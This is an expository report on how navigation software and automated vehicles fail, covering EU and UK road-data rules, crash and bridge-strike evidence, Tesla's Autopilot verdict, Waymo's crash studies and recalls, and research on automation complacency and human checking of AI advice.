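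On 10 March 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed the southbound A3 near Wiesbaden as closed for more than half a day, and drivers who left the motorway filled the city's streets at rush hour. In the City of Wiesbaden's *False Report Circulated for Hours*, the head of the transport department, Andreas Kowol, complained above all about how long Google took to correct the error. 9colonne's *Phantom closure on the Brenner highway* describes a similar episode in northern Italy, where the company that runs the motorway confirmed that it was fully open. In such cases, the people who know the state of the road work for a different organisation from the people who can change the map.

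### Who keeps the road data true

After the closures in Germany, a Google spokesperson said that its map information came from outside providers, public sources and users, according to Slashdot's *Google Maps Falsely Told Drivers in Germany That Roads Across the Country*. Each of these groups notices different things. Map companies can survey a whole country but may not return to a quiet road for years. Drivers find out about a crash within minutes and report it by pressing a button or by slowing down with a phone in the car. Road authorities know about planned closures and legal restrictions because they order them.

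However, drivers' movements are a poor guide to what is legal. *In Berlin, Google Maps and TomTom encourage car drivers to disregard the law*, an article by the German organisation AlgorithmWatch, found that both services sent cars along streets that the city had set aside mainly for bicycles. In a 2017 study of one of these streets, 97 of 100 car drivers were using it illegally. A planner that learned only from traffic would have treated the street as open to cars. After the article appeared, Google corrected the streets named in it but left the cause in place, and went on sending drivers down other cycle streets in Germany.

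Governments have tried to put road authorities' knowledge into a form that route planners can read. In the EU, the main rule is the European Commission's Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/670, adopted in February 2022. It requires holders of certain types of road data to make the data accessible in a standard format through a national access point, a single place in each country where navigation companies and others can find them. These types include road closures, one-way streets and limits on weight, length, width and height.

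The duties take effect in two stages. Since 1 January 2025, they have covered all the listed types of data on motorways and other major roads, and on other public roads the types that the Commission classes as crucial, which warn of blocked roads, fines or danger. From 1 January 2028, all the listed types must be accessible for every public road. According to the Commission's explanatory memorandum, once a country makes its traffic rules and temporary traffic measures accessible, companies that provide traffic information must use them. This gives authorities a reason to publish, since their data will then affect where people drive.

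The regulation applies only to data that already exist in machine-readable form, so it does not require anyone to collect new data or digitise paper records. The Commission's advisers studied a stricter option that would have required countries to create the missing data, but this would have exceeded the Commission's powers under the parent directive. They also found that data on current conditions, such as closures and changing speed limits, covered only a limited share of the network, especially away from major roads. Most private roads are outside the regulation. It therefore helps less on mountain tracks than on motorways, where many drivers would report a problem anyway.

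In the United States, the Work Zone Data Exchange is a common format for publishing where and when roadworks will take place. It saves navigation companies from interpreting a different kind of record for every state. But road agencies are not obliged to publish just because the format exists.

The UK is behind the EU on compulsory publication, but its plan would go further by requiring authorities to produce the digital data. A traffic regulation order is the legal document that creates a restriction, such as a speed limit or a one-way street, and it is usually on paper. The British government's *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service* (2025) describes a central store of machine-readable extracts from these orders. Anyone who registers can use the data for free, and the government lists satnav routing as one of its purposes. The extract is not a legal document, so if somebody copies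 an order wrongly, the restriction in the original order still applies.

Authorities do not yet have to use this store. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, section 93 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 came into force on 15 May 2026. The section lets ministers require authorities to supply information about traffic restrictions, partly so that self-driving vehicles can receive it. The Department for Transport's *Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* states that a duty to publish in England still depends on further legislation. In January 2025, the department asked for views on draft regulations, as Moran (2025) reported in *Consultation on draft regulations for digital traffic orders*.

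By 29 September 2026 the regulations had still not gone before Parliament, according to AppyWay's *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* (2026). AppyWay sells software to councils, so it has an interest in making the matter sound urgent. It expects councils to have about 12 weeks to comply once the regulations pass, and says the government will pay each highway authority in England £37,000 towards the cost. The requirement it describes applies to new orders, so a restriction a council made twenty years ago could remain on paper.

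All these schemes are better at passing on decisions than at detecting events. When a council closes a street for roadworks, an official has to record the closure, and the rules can require the official to share that record. But if a flood carries away a bridge at night, nobody can report it until someone notices.

### Evidence from crashes and bridge strikes

Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, asked several police departments and safety agencies in the United States and Germany and found no official register of accidents in which navigation software played a part. They therefore used news reports, as public health researchers do to study rare events that nobody records centrally. They searched a news database for articles in English from 2010 onwards and found 408 relevant ones. After removing opinion columns and duplicates, they had reports of 158 separate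 incidents.

Two members of the team, each with degrees in both geography and computer science, classified the incidents. They first classified the same 40 articles independently to measure their agreement. Their agreement on what had gone wrong with the technology was 0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is good for judgements of this kind, though it leaves some room for doubt about individual cases.

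The 158 incidents included 52 deaths. Ninety were crashes, 31 left a vehicle stranded or stuck, and 25 were long detours. The rest involved trespassing or driving on the wrong side of the road. Fifty-one of the crashes involved only one vehicle, which had typically hit a wall or building on a narrow road or the underside of a low bridge. Such crashes made up 57 per cent of the total, compared with 15 per cent in a representative sample of crashes reported to police in the United States. The two sets of data aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that navigation errors cause distinctive kinds of accident.

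The reports gave enough detail to identify a technological cause in about 120 cases. In 64 of them, the map included the road but some fact about it was missing or wrong, most often its width, surface or other physical condition (30 cases) or the clearance under a bridge (17). Unclear directions accounted for 18 cases and unsuitable route preferences for another 18. In 8 cases the software or the driver had picked the wrong place with a similar name, and in 7 the software had put an address in the wrong location. Only 5 involved a road or other object that was missing from the map or drawn incorrectly. This fits the earlier argument that a missing road usually causes only a detour.

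Temporary blockages accounted for only 3 cases, so the collapsed bridge is not typical. More often, the road existed but was too narrow, too low or too muddy for the vehicle. Lin and colleagues suspect that map companies add roads faster than they add the facts needed to route people safely. They suggest leaving a road out of the network until the company knows at least its surface and clearance height. They also propose taking the weather into account, so that a planner would not send an ordinary car down a dirt road after heavy rain.

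The study is still a helpful guide to the kinds of error that can occur, but its percentages are best treated as historical, because the reports date from 2010 to about 2016 and the software has had ten years to change. The share of fatal incidents is probably too high, since news organisations tend to report deaths more readily than inconveniences. Some deaths may be missed, which would partly offset this bias, because when a driver dies alone there may be no one to say that she was following a route. Five English-speaking countries produced 97 per cent of the articles. Lin later included the study in a doctoral dissertation, together with designs meant to reduce the most prominent causes.

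Vehicles regularly hit low railway bridges in Britain. Network Rail, which owns and maintains most of the country's railway infrastructure, counted 1,706 strikes on its bridges in 2025/26, or about one every five hours (*Mind the height*, 2026). They caused 185,319 minutes of delay to trains and cost around £13.25 million. The count was 1,532 in 2023/24 (*Bridge bashes hit passengers with over 100 days in rail delays*) and 1,666 in 2024/25 (*A vehicle hits a rail bridge every five hours*, 2025), so it has risen by about 11 per cent in two years. It is still lower than the 2,039 that Business Motoring's *Fleet operators warned as bridge strikes peak in October* gives for 2017.

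These figures do not show how many of the drivers were following navigation software, or whether the software had details of their vehicles. Business Motoring also reports research by Network Rail in which 43 per cent of lorry drivers admitted not measuring their vehicle before setting off, and 52 per cent admitted not considering low bridges when planning a route. Even a complete record of bridge heights is little help to a driver who doesn't know the height of her lorry.

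Publicity doesn't seem to be enough either. Vehicles struck one railway bridge over the A5 at Hinckley, in Leicestershire, 26 times in 2025/26. The bridge's height doesn't change, so this defeater is very easy to record. Nation.Cymru's *Vehicles hit railway bridges 72 times across Wales and the borders* reports that Network Rail and the city council put up height barriers on both approaches to the bridge at Bishton Road in Newport. The barriers keep vehicles that are too tall from reaching the bridge, whether the driver is using lorry software, car software or a paper map.

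### Four kinds of failure

It helps to sort these failures by what went wrong, since each kind calls for a different repair.

| What went wrong | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The data were wrong | Google Maps shows an open motorway as closed | Comparing the closure with the road authority's records |
| The world changed | A flood destroys a bridge that is still on the map | A quick report to the map company, and a barrier at the site |
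| The planner did not allow for the vehicle or user | A lorry follows a car's route to a low bridge | Asking for the vehicle's height and using it |
| The driver misread the instructions | A driver told to turn right turns onto a railway line | Clearer directions at confusing junctions |

In both of the first two kinds of failure, the map and the road disagree, and the driver may have no way to tell whether the data were wrong from the start or the road has changed since. A company can catch wrong data by checking them before they go into the map. That check would not catch a later bridge collapse, because the entry was correct when the company made it, so somebody has to look at the bridge again. A reported closure is also easier to check if the authority's own list of closures is complete. If the list is incomplete, a closure's absence from it is only weak evidence that the report is wrong.

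A planner can choose a route that doesn't suit the vehicle or user even when every fact in its map is true. A lane may be wide enough for a car but too narrow for a lorry, and a dirt road may suit an off-road vehicle but not a hired saloon. The route may also not be what the user wants. Lin and colleagues describe a Canadian couple in rural Nevada who chose the "shortest path" option, which took them onto a road that got little maintenance. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died. They got the route they had asked for, but the label "shortest" gave no indication of what kind of road they would be on.

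Drivers are not always at fault when they misread an instruction. In one incident that Lin and colleagues collected, a motorway slip road ran right beside a railway line. A driver whose device gave the instruction to turn right turned onto the tracks in the dark. About ten kilometres later a train destroyed the car, though he had jumped out in time. In another case, a driver's instructions were to take the first left at a roundabout. The first opening on the left was a motorway exit ramp, and she died after driving up it the wrong way. Both instructions made sense on the map, where illegal turns don't appear.

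The software may even have reinforced the mistake on the railway line by showing the car on a nearby road. Satellite positions are slightly inaccurate, so navigation software usually moves the vehicle's displayed position to the nearest road, which can be a few metres from the rails the car is actually on. Lin and colleagues think this probably happened in three incidents in which people drove along railway tracks. They suggest that when the measured position stays slightly off the road, the software should ask the driver to look around and confirm that the car is on a road.

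Some cases belong to more than one kind. A British family in Australia was stranded for four days on an unsealed road that heavy rain had turned to mud. The road had changed, and the route was also unsuitable for their car in such weather. The 17 cases that Lin and colleagues classified under clearance height are ambiguous for a different reason. The map may have lacked the bridge's height, or the planner may have lacked the lorry's height. A surveyor could fix only the first problem, but which one occurred may be unclear from a news report.

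The 8 cases of similar place names do not fit the table well, because the error was in the goal. A group of skiers who wanted to go to La Plagne, a resort in the Alps, arrived in Plagne, a town 715 kilometres away in the south of France, though the planner's route to Plagne may have been excellent.

### What the counts leave out

These figures don't give the risk of a journey, because nobody has published how many journeys there were. Navigation software would be very dangerous if the 158 incidents came from a million trips, but very safe if they came from a hundred billion. The search also missed some incidents, so the number of failures is unknown too.

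The lack of a trip count also makes it hard to say who is most at risk. In the incidents where Lin and colleagues could tell whether the driver was local, 78 per cent of drivers were not. This may mean that navigation errors are more dangerous for people in unfamiliar places, since a local driver probably knows about the low bridge. But people also use navigation software more when they are away from home, as the study acknowledges. If non-locals made 78 per cent of the trips with navigation software, their risk per trip would be the same as that of locals. If they made only 30 per cent of the trips, their risk would be about eight times as high.

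The rise in bridge strikes also has several possible explanations. There may be more tall vehicles on the road, drivers may be taking less care, or Network Rail may be recording a larger share of strikes. Counts of lorry journeys near low bridges would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The counts also don't show how drivers would have fared without the software. People got lost and hit bridges using paper maps too, and Lin and colleagues note that navigation software has probably saved many lives, for instance by guiding people to emergency services. To find out whether a planner makes a particular kind of journey safer, someone would have to compare failures per trip with and without it, for similar vehicles on similar roads. Navigation companies are best placed to count the trips, but they may not hear about a crash, and the police who attend one may not record whether the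 driver was following the software's route.

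## Setting the limits within which the system may act

A driver heading for a mountain hut has to decide where to stop relying on her route planner. If the car also steers itself, she may not have time to decide, because the car could already be moving fast along an unsuitable road when she notices. Engineers therefore state in advance the conditions in which an automated driving system should work, called its operational design domain. These may include certain types of road, a mapped area, a range of speeds, daylight or dry weather. The domain is in effect the maker's claim about which part of the road network is structured enough for the system.

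### Who drives, who watches and who takes over

SAE International, an engineering association, defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. The level depends only on how the person and the system divide the work, so a higher level does not mean that the system drives better.

| Level | Who steers and controls the speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the system cannot continue |
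|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver | The driver | The driver is already driving |
| 1 | The system does one, the driver the other | The driver | The driver |
| 2 | The system | The driver | The driver |
| 3 | The system, within its limits | The system | The driver, on request |
| 4 | The system, within its limits | The system | The system |
| 5 | The system, everywhere | The system | The system |

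Navigation software leaves an ordinary car at Level 0, since the driver still does all the driving. The public can buy many cars with Level 2 systems, but Level 3 is very rare and Level 5 does not exist yet, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. A Level 3 car needs someone in the driver's seat who can take over when the system prompts them, whereas a Level 4 car has to handle the situation without human help when it reaches the edge of its domain. A passenger might not notice this difference on a normal day.

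When an automated car can't or shouldn't finish a trip, it must reach what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. For example, if heavy snow blinds its sensors, the car might pull into a lay-by. If there isn't one, it might have to stop in its lane with its hazard lights on, which is worse but probably better than driving on. The danger of stopping depends on the surroundings, and is much greater on a level crossing than on a quiet street, where a stationary car is a nuisance. A car that stops in its lane also relies on other drivers to see it and find a way round.

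### Warnings, supervision and technical blocks

Suppose a manufacturer has designed a Level 2 system for motorways, where there are no junctions or pedestrians. The manufacturer could keep the system off other roads in three ways.

The cheapest way to set a limit is to put a warning in the manual. It works only if the driver has read it, remembers it and recognises that she is on the wrong kind of road. Someone who borrows or hires the car may never open the manual. The signs at the motorcycle bridge near Bangkok had the same weakness.

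The second is to rely on the driver's supervision. Of the three, only this one can catch defeaters that nobody thought to list, such as a mattress in the road. However, IIHS notes that the monotony of supervising tires people's attention and that many drivers trust these systems too much, and experiments on human supervision support this. Supervision is also a strange way to enforce a limit on where the system may operate, because the driver who wrongly switched it on is the person who is supposed to notice the mistake.

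The third is a technical block. With geofencing, the car compares its position with a map of approved roads and will not switch the system on anywhere else. General Motors' Super Cruise, which is also Level 2, works this way. The driver doesn't have to know the rule, just as a lorry driver doesn't have to know the height of the bridge at Bishton Road if a barrier stops her lorry first. But a geofence depends on an accurate map, and it restricts only where the system can be used, so it doesn't prevent use in bad weather or by an inattentive driver. The car also needs a safe way to hand over control if it leaves the approved area while the system is on.

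Blocking the system outside the approved area can also make driving less safe. On a rural road there, the system might have kept a drowsy driver in her lane. This is the best argument for leaving the choice to drivers, and it is reasonable where the system mostly adds to what an attentive driver does. It is much weaker if drivers look away because the system is on.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, a Level 2 system that steers and controls the car's speed. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). It hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV.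 The crash killed her and severely injured him.

Tesla had used the first two ways of enforcing a limit but not the third. Its manual described Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, as intended for fully attentive drivers on highways and limited-access roads. Traffic joins and leaves limited-access roads by ramps, so nothing crosses them. McGee's road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light, but nothing in the car prevented him from using Autopilot there.

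The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order changes, had already asked for such a block. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict these systems to the conditions they were designed for. After another fatal crash with a crossing lorry, at Delray Beach in March 2019, Tesla told the NTSB that operational design domain limits did not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where using it is acceptable. The Key Largo crash happened eight weeks after the one at Delray Beach.

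Tesla's reply fits the table of levels, since at Level 2 the driver is responsible for watching the road. But it doesn't follow that the car should let the driver switch the system on anywhere. Drivers can have a duty to watch and still be bad at it, and a manufacturer that knows this can reduce the number of places where a lapse would be fatal.

Benavides's family and Angulo sued. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025) covers the opinion that sent the case to a jury. The plaintiffs argued that McGee had been misled about how safe Autopilot was, and that defects in the car contributed to the crash. Tesla blamed McGee alone, saying that while he searched for his phone, he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control.

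In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Together these sums are 33 per cent of the full compensation, about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total Tesla owed to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla had reportedly turned down a chance to settle for $60 million.

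Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict. It also complained that references to statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled the jury (Electrek, 2026). Bloom refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

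The case then went to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In September the plaintiffs urged the court to uphold the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still open in November, when Tesla again attributed the crash to McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Business groups support Tesla, arguing that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*).

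The amount could fall even if Tesla loses on the main question. Tesla says, according to Electrek, that the two sides agreed before the trial to cap punitive damages at three times the compensation. If the court applied the cap to Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. If it used the full $129 million, the cap would be about $387 million, too high to reduce the damages.

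It is unclear how far the verdict supports geofencing. According to Autoblog, the jury thought the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped to make drivers inattentive. That could refer to the lack of geofencing, the way the car monitored its driver, or Tesla's advertising. It is also uncertain whether geofencing would have saved Benavides. With Autopilot unavailable, McGee might have left the phone on the floor until he could stop, or he might have bent down anyway. The case for geofencing depends on how many drivers would wait.

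### How safe a car can be inside its limits

Waymo's driverless taxis are Level 4 vehicles that drive only in areas the company has mapped and approved, so passengers cannot take them outside their domain. They can therefore be used to assess how well a system performs when it stays within its limits.

Waymo's researchers have published the main peer-reviewed comparisons. The first covered 7.1 million miles without a human driver and found 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury, and 55 per cent fewer crashes reported to police, than for human drivers. The second, Kusano and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), extended this to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Awan's *Waymo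 research* (2026) reports that the journal that published these comparisons has accepted two newer Waymo studies, on how crash risk varies with time and place.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS preprint submitted to a journal, provides an independent check by comparing about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same urban areas. During those years Waymo had to report even very minor contacts to the government, whereas about half of human crashes are never reported to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of every reported crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about it.

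By this standard Waymo's cars had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Crashes with injuries were 81 per cent less frequent. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40 per cent less often, but the confidence interval for that figure includes no difference.

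The results are less clear for smaller groups. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 per cent higher than the human rate, but this is based on only three crashes, and the interval runs from 62 per cent lower to more than three times as high. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 per cent above the human one, based on two crashes. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one in 50 million miles. Dividing three by the number of miles, as with trips, shows that this record is compatible with a fatal crash rate of up to 0.06 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate of 0.022.

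Waymo reports more recent figures on its website, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The choice of benchmark makes a large difference. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues make neither adjustment and cover the whole urban area. The two sources also count Waymo's crashes differently. Both find a large reduction in injury crashes in the city, about 90 per cent according to Waymo and 76 per cent according to Teoh and colleagues.

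Part of the reduction occurs because nearly half the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside, which left fewer people to injure. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat. Teoh and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to new cities or to other companies, which do not publish the miles they drive.

The most important limit is that these results apply only to a particular operational design domain. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study, so the researchers left freeways out of the human figures as well. Waymo has since started using freeways. In July, it told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. The cars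 sometimes failed to recognise the zone, or gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard. The low crash rate on city streets was no evidence of how the cars would handle these zones, because they had never encountered one without a driver. A company that extends the domain has to collect some of its evidence again.

### The school-bus recall

Drivers in the United States must usually stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, since children may be crossing. Waymo's cars stopped, but some then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. After a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, a car waiting behind a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's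 way and move off to make room.

A car should usually get out of a bus's way, but not when the bus's lights are flashing. The software had information that the car was in the way and that the lights were flashing, but it wrongly gave priority to the first fact. Waymo had introduced the fault into a previously working feature by changing another part of the program. Limiting the cars to a map of approved roads would not have prevented the error, because they were already inside their approved domain.

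Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. It decided on a software fix on 30 October and installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The cars received 12 traffic citations and hit nobody. In early December, with the fix already in place, Waymo decided to issue a formal recall.

The Austin school district counted 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo described software updates in a letter of 5 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the fix, but that can't explain the incidents of 12 and 14 January 2026. The NTSB is investigating those incidents and has not yet determined their cause, so they may come from a different fault.

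Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the district wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could be sure that its cars would obey the law. This timed geofence would not have covered every bus stop, but it would have been quick to apply. Because a temporary limit like this does not depend on knowing the cause, it can protect people while engineers are still working out what went wrong.

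### When the structure itself fails

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic lights (eWeek, *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*, 2025). Some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, 2025). One resident told Fortune (2025) that five of them were crowding the junction outside his flat, and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them to pick him up. Waymo suspended its service that evening and, according to Mission Local (2025), resumed it the next afternoon.

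Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars are designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day. But a car sometimes sends staff a request to confirm that it is making the safest choice. That day, so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

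A surge in demand can create a long queue. Suppose the staff can answer 100 requests an hour from cars and usually receive 50. If a power cut raises this to 300, 200 cars will be waiting after an hour, and the last of them will wait another two hours. This can happen even if no single junction is difficult. Testing one dark junction at a time would not have revealed the problem, because the delay arose from many cars sharing the same staff.

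According to an analysis by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some robotaxis also blocked others directly, so staff might have had to move particular cars first to free the rest. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Agre and Horswill's agent can deal with one part of a task while leaving the others alone, but this was no longer possible with the cars.

Mobile phone networks failed too. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) emphasises the danger when cars lose contact with their remote staff, whereas Waymo's account concerns the backlog of requests to those staff. More staff would shorten the backlog but would not help a car with no signal. Waymo's main change was to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but it also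 removes some human checks when the streets are unusually chaotic, so it is an improvement only if the cars can handle those conditions well enough without them.

Stopping may be a reasonable minimal risk condition for one car, because other traffic can go round it. When many cars stop at the same junctions, other traffic can't get past, so stopping is no longer safe. Axios raises the possibility of hundreds of stationary robotaxis blocking the streets during an earthquake, flood or fire. Stopping would then fail as a fallback in the kind of emergency that made a fallback necessary.

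An operational design domain therefore needs to cover failures of the structure the system relies on, including failures in many places at once. For Waymo, this could mean a limit for the whole fleet. If more than a certain number of cars are waiting for an answer, the others stop taking passengers and park while they can still reach a parking space. Each car also needs an instruction for losing contact with the staff that it can follow without a phone signal.

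Other kinds of structure can also fail. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its software again because a car on a faster road might slow for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The road was still on the approved map, but deep water had taken away the properties for which Waymo approved it. A geofence drawn in dry weather does not account for flooding, so somebody has to be able to redraw it quickly.

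From July 2026, a California law passed in 2024, Assembly Bill 1777, lets emergency officials tell a driverless car company to keep its vehicles out of an area. The company then has two minutes to direct them away. This should help in a flood or a fire, when officials often know about the danger before the cars' sensors could detect it. But if the mobile network is down, the company may be unable to pass the order on to its cars.

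## Arranging monitoring and correction

Things will sometimes go wrong with an automated system even within limits its operator has set carefully, and somebody has to notice. The user may not be able to do this, even though she seems the natural choice because she is there when it happens and has the most to lose.

### What automation leaves to people

Automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder, as the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the others to the operator. These usually include taking over when the automatic control fails. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so after a long period of watching, an operator who once adjusted the process smoothly may overshoot and have to correct herself like a beginner. When she takes over,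 something has probably gone wrong with the process, so it needs more skill than usual.

Knowledge of the plant fades as well, because people most easily remember what they use often. An operator also needs to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge mentions operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over in a hurry does not have that time. A driver whose navigation fails in an unfamiliar city may not know which side of the city she is on, even though she drove the whole way herself.

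Watching a plant for faults is hard to sustain. Bainbridge cites studies which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making the operator write down readings doesn't guarantee attention either, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if a plant uses a computer because the computer makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell which of its decisions are wrong.

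Some of this applies less to drivers. A driver following directions in an ordinary car still steers, so she watches the road and has a fair chance of seeing a barrier or a flood. Bainbridge says that people in manual control notice abnormal changes in whatever they look at as part of the task, but may miss changes elsewhere. Steering requires a driver to look at the road surface and other cars, but not to check whether the whole route makes sense. This may help explain how the skiers bound for La Plagne ended up in the wrong town. When the car steers itself, she may also stop watching the road, as George McGee did in *Benavides v. Tesla* when he reached for his phone.

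Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automatic systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A driver could do something similar by finding her own way on easy trips, when a mistake does little harm. Bainbridge thinks the response must be automatic when a failure leaves only seconds to act. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says nobody should build the plant.

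### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system less when it is usually right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that it makes people miss failures. Their 40 participants used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The main task was to keep a target centred with a joystick and move fuel between tanks by hand, while software watched gauges for malfunctions. The participants also had to catch any malfunction the software missed.

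Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe this design, with 24 participants. There were 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, and each lasted ten seconds unless the software or the participant dealt with it first. For one group, the software's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5 per cent) for half of this group and 9 (56.25 per cent) for the other half. For the second group, the software switched between these two levels every ten minutes. All the participants knew that the software was not completely reliable.

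The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. After that, people with variable software caught more of the malfunctions that the software missed in every ten-minute block. Their detection rate rose above 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the rate in the constant group stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the automatic monitoring. The constant group then improved, but still did worse than the variable group.

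Within the constant group, software quality made no significant difference, even though people with the worse version had seven failures to find every ten minutes and the others had only two. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. But people seem to have formed an opinion of the software early and then stopped testing it, whether it was good or bad.

When monitoring the gauges was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently. This is a reason to give monitoring to someone who isn't also driving. The result is consistent with Bainbridge's half-hour limit, which applies when very little happens, because a gauge went wrong about every 40 seconds.

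Users of navigation software see far fewer failures than this. If one trip in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, a driver who makes two trips a day will meet one about every 14 years. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could be a problem even with software 99 to 100 per cent reliable, though they had not tested this. It seems likely, since a driver would have even less reason to keep checking. Calling her careless would be harsh, because nearly all of her checks would find nothing.

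### How well people check AI advice

In more recent experiments, people check advice from AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. The size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for their decisions.

How often people catch errors also depends on the type of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves so that they could choose the errors. Participants caught 82 per cent of errors in the digits and about 77 per cent of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31 per cent of errors that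 required an understanding of the rules, even though the rules were on the screen. Similarly, a driver can easily see that a road ends at a fence, but she needs to know the rules to see that her car may not use a cycle street.

Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, though the bonus was only 75 pence. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors. When participants had to supply a correction for each figure they rejected, they rejected fewer figures, both correct and incorrect.

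Experience helps people catch a system's errors, but not enough. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figure fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

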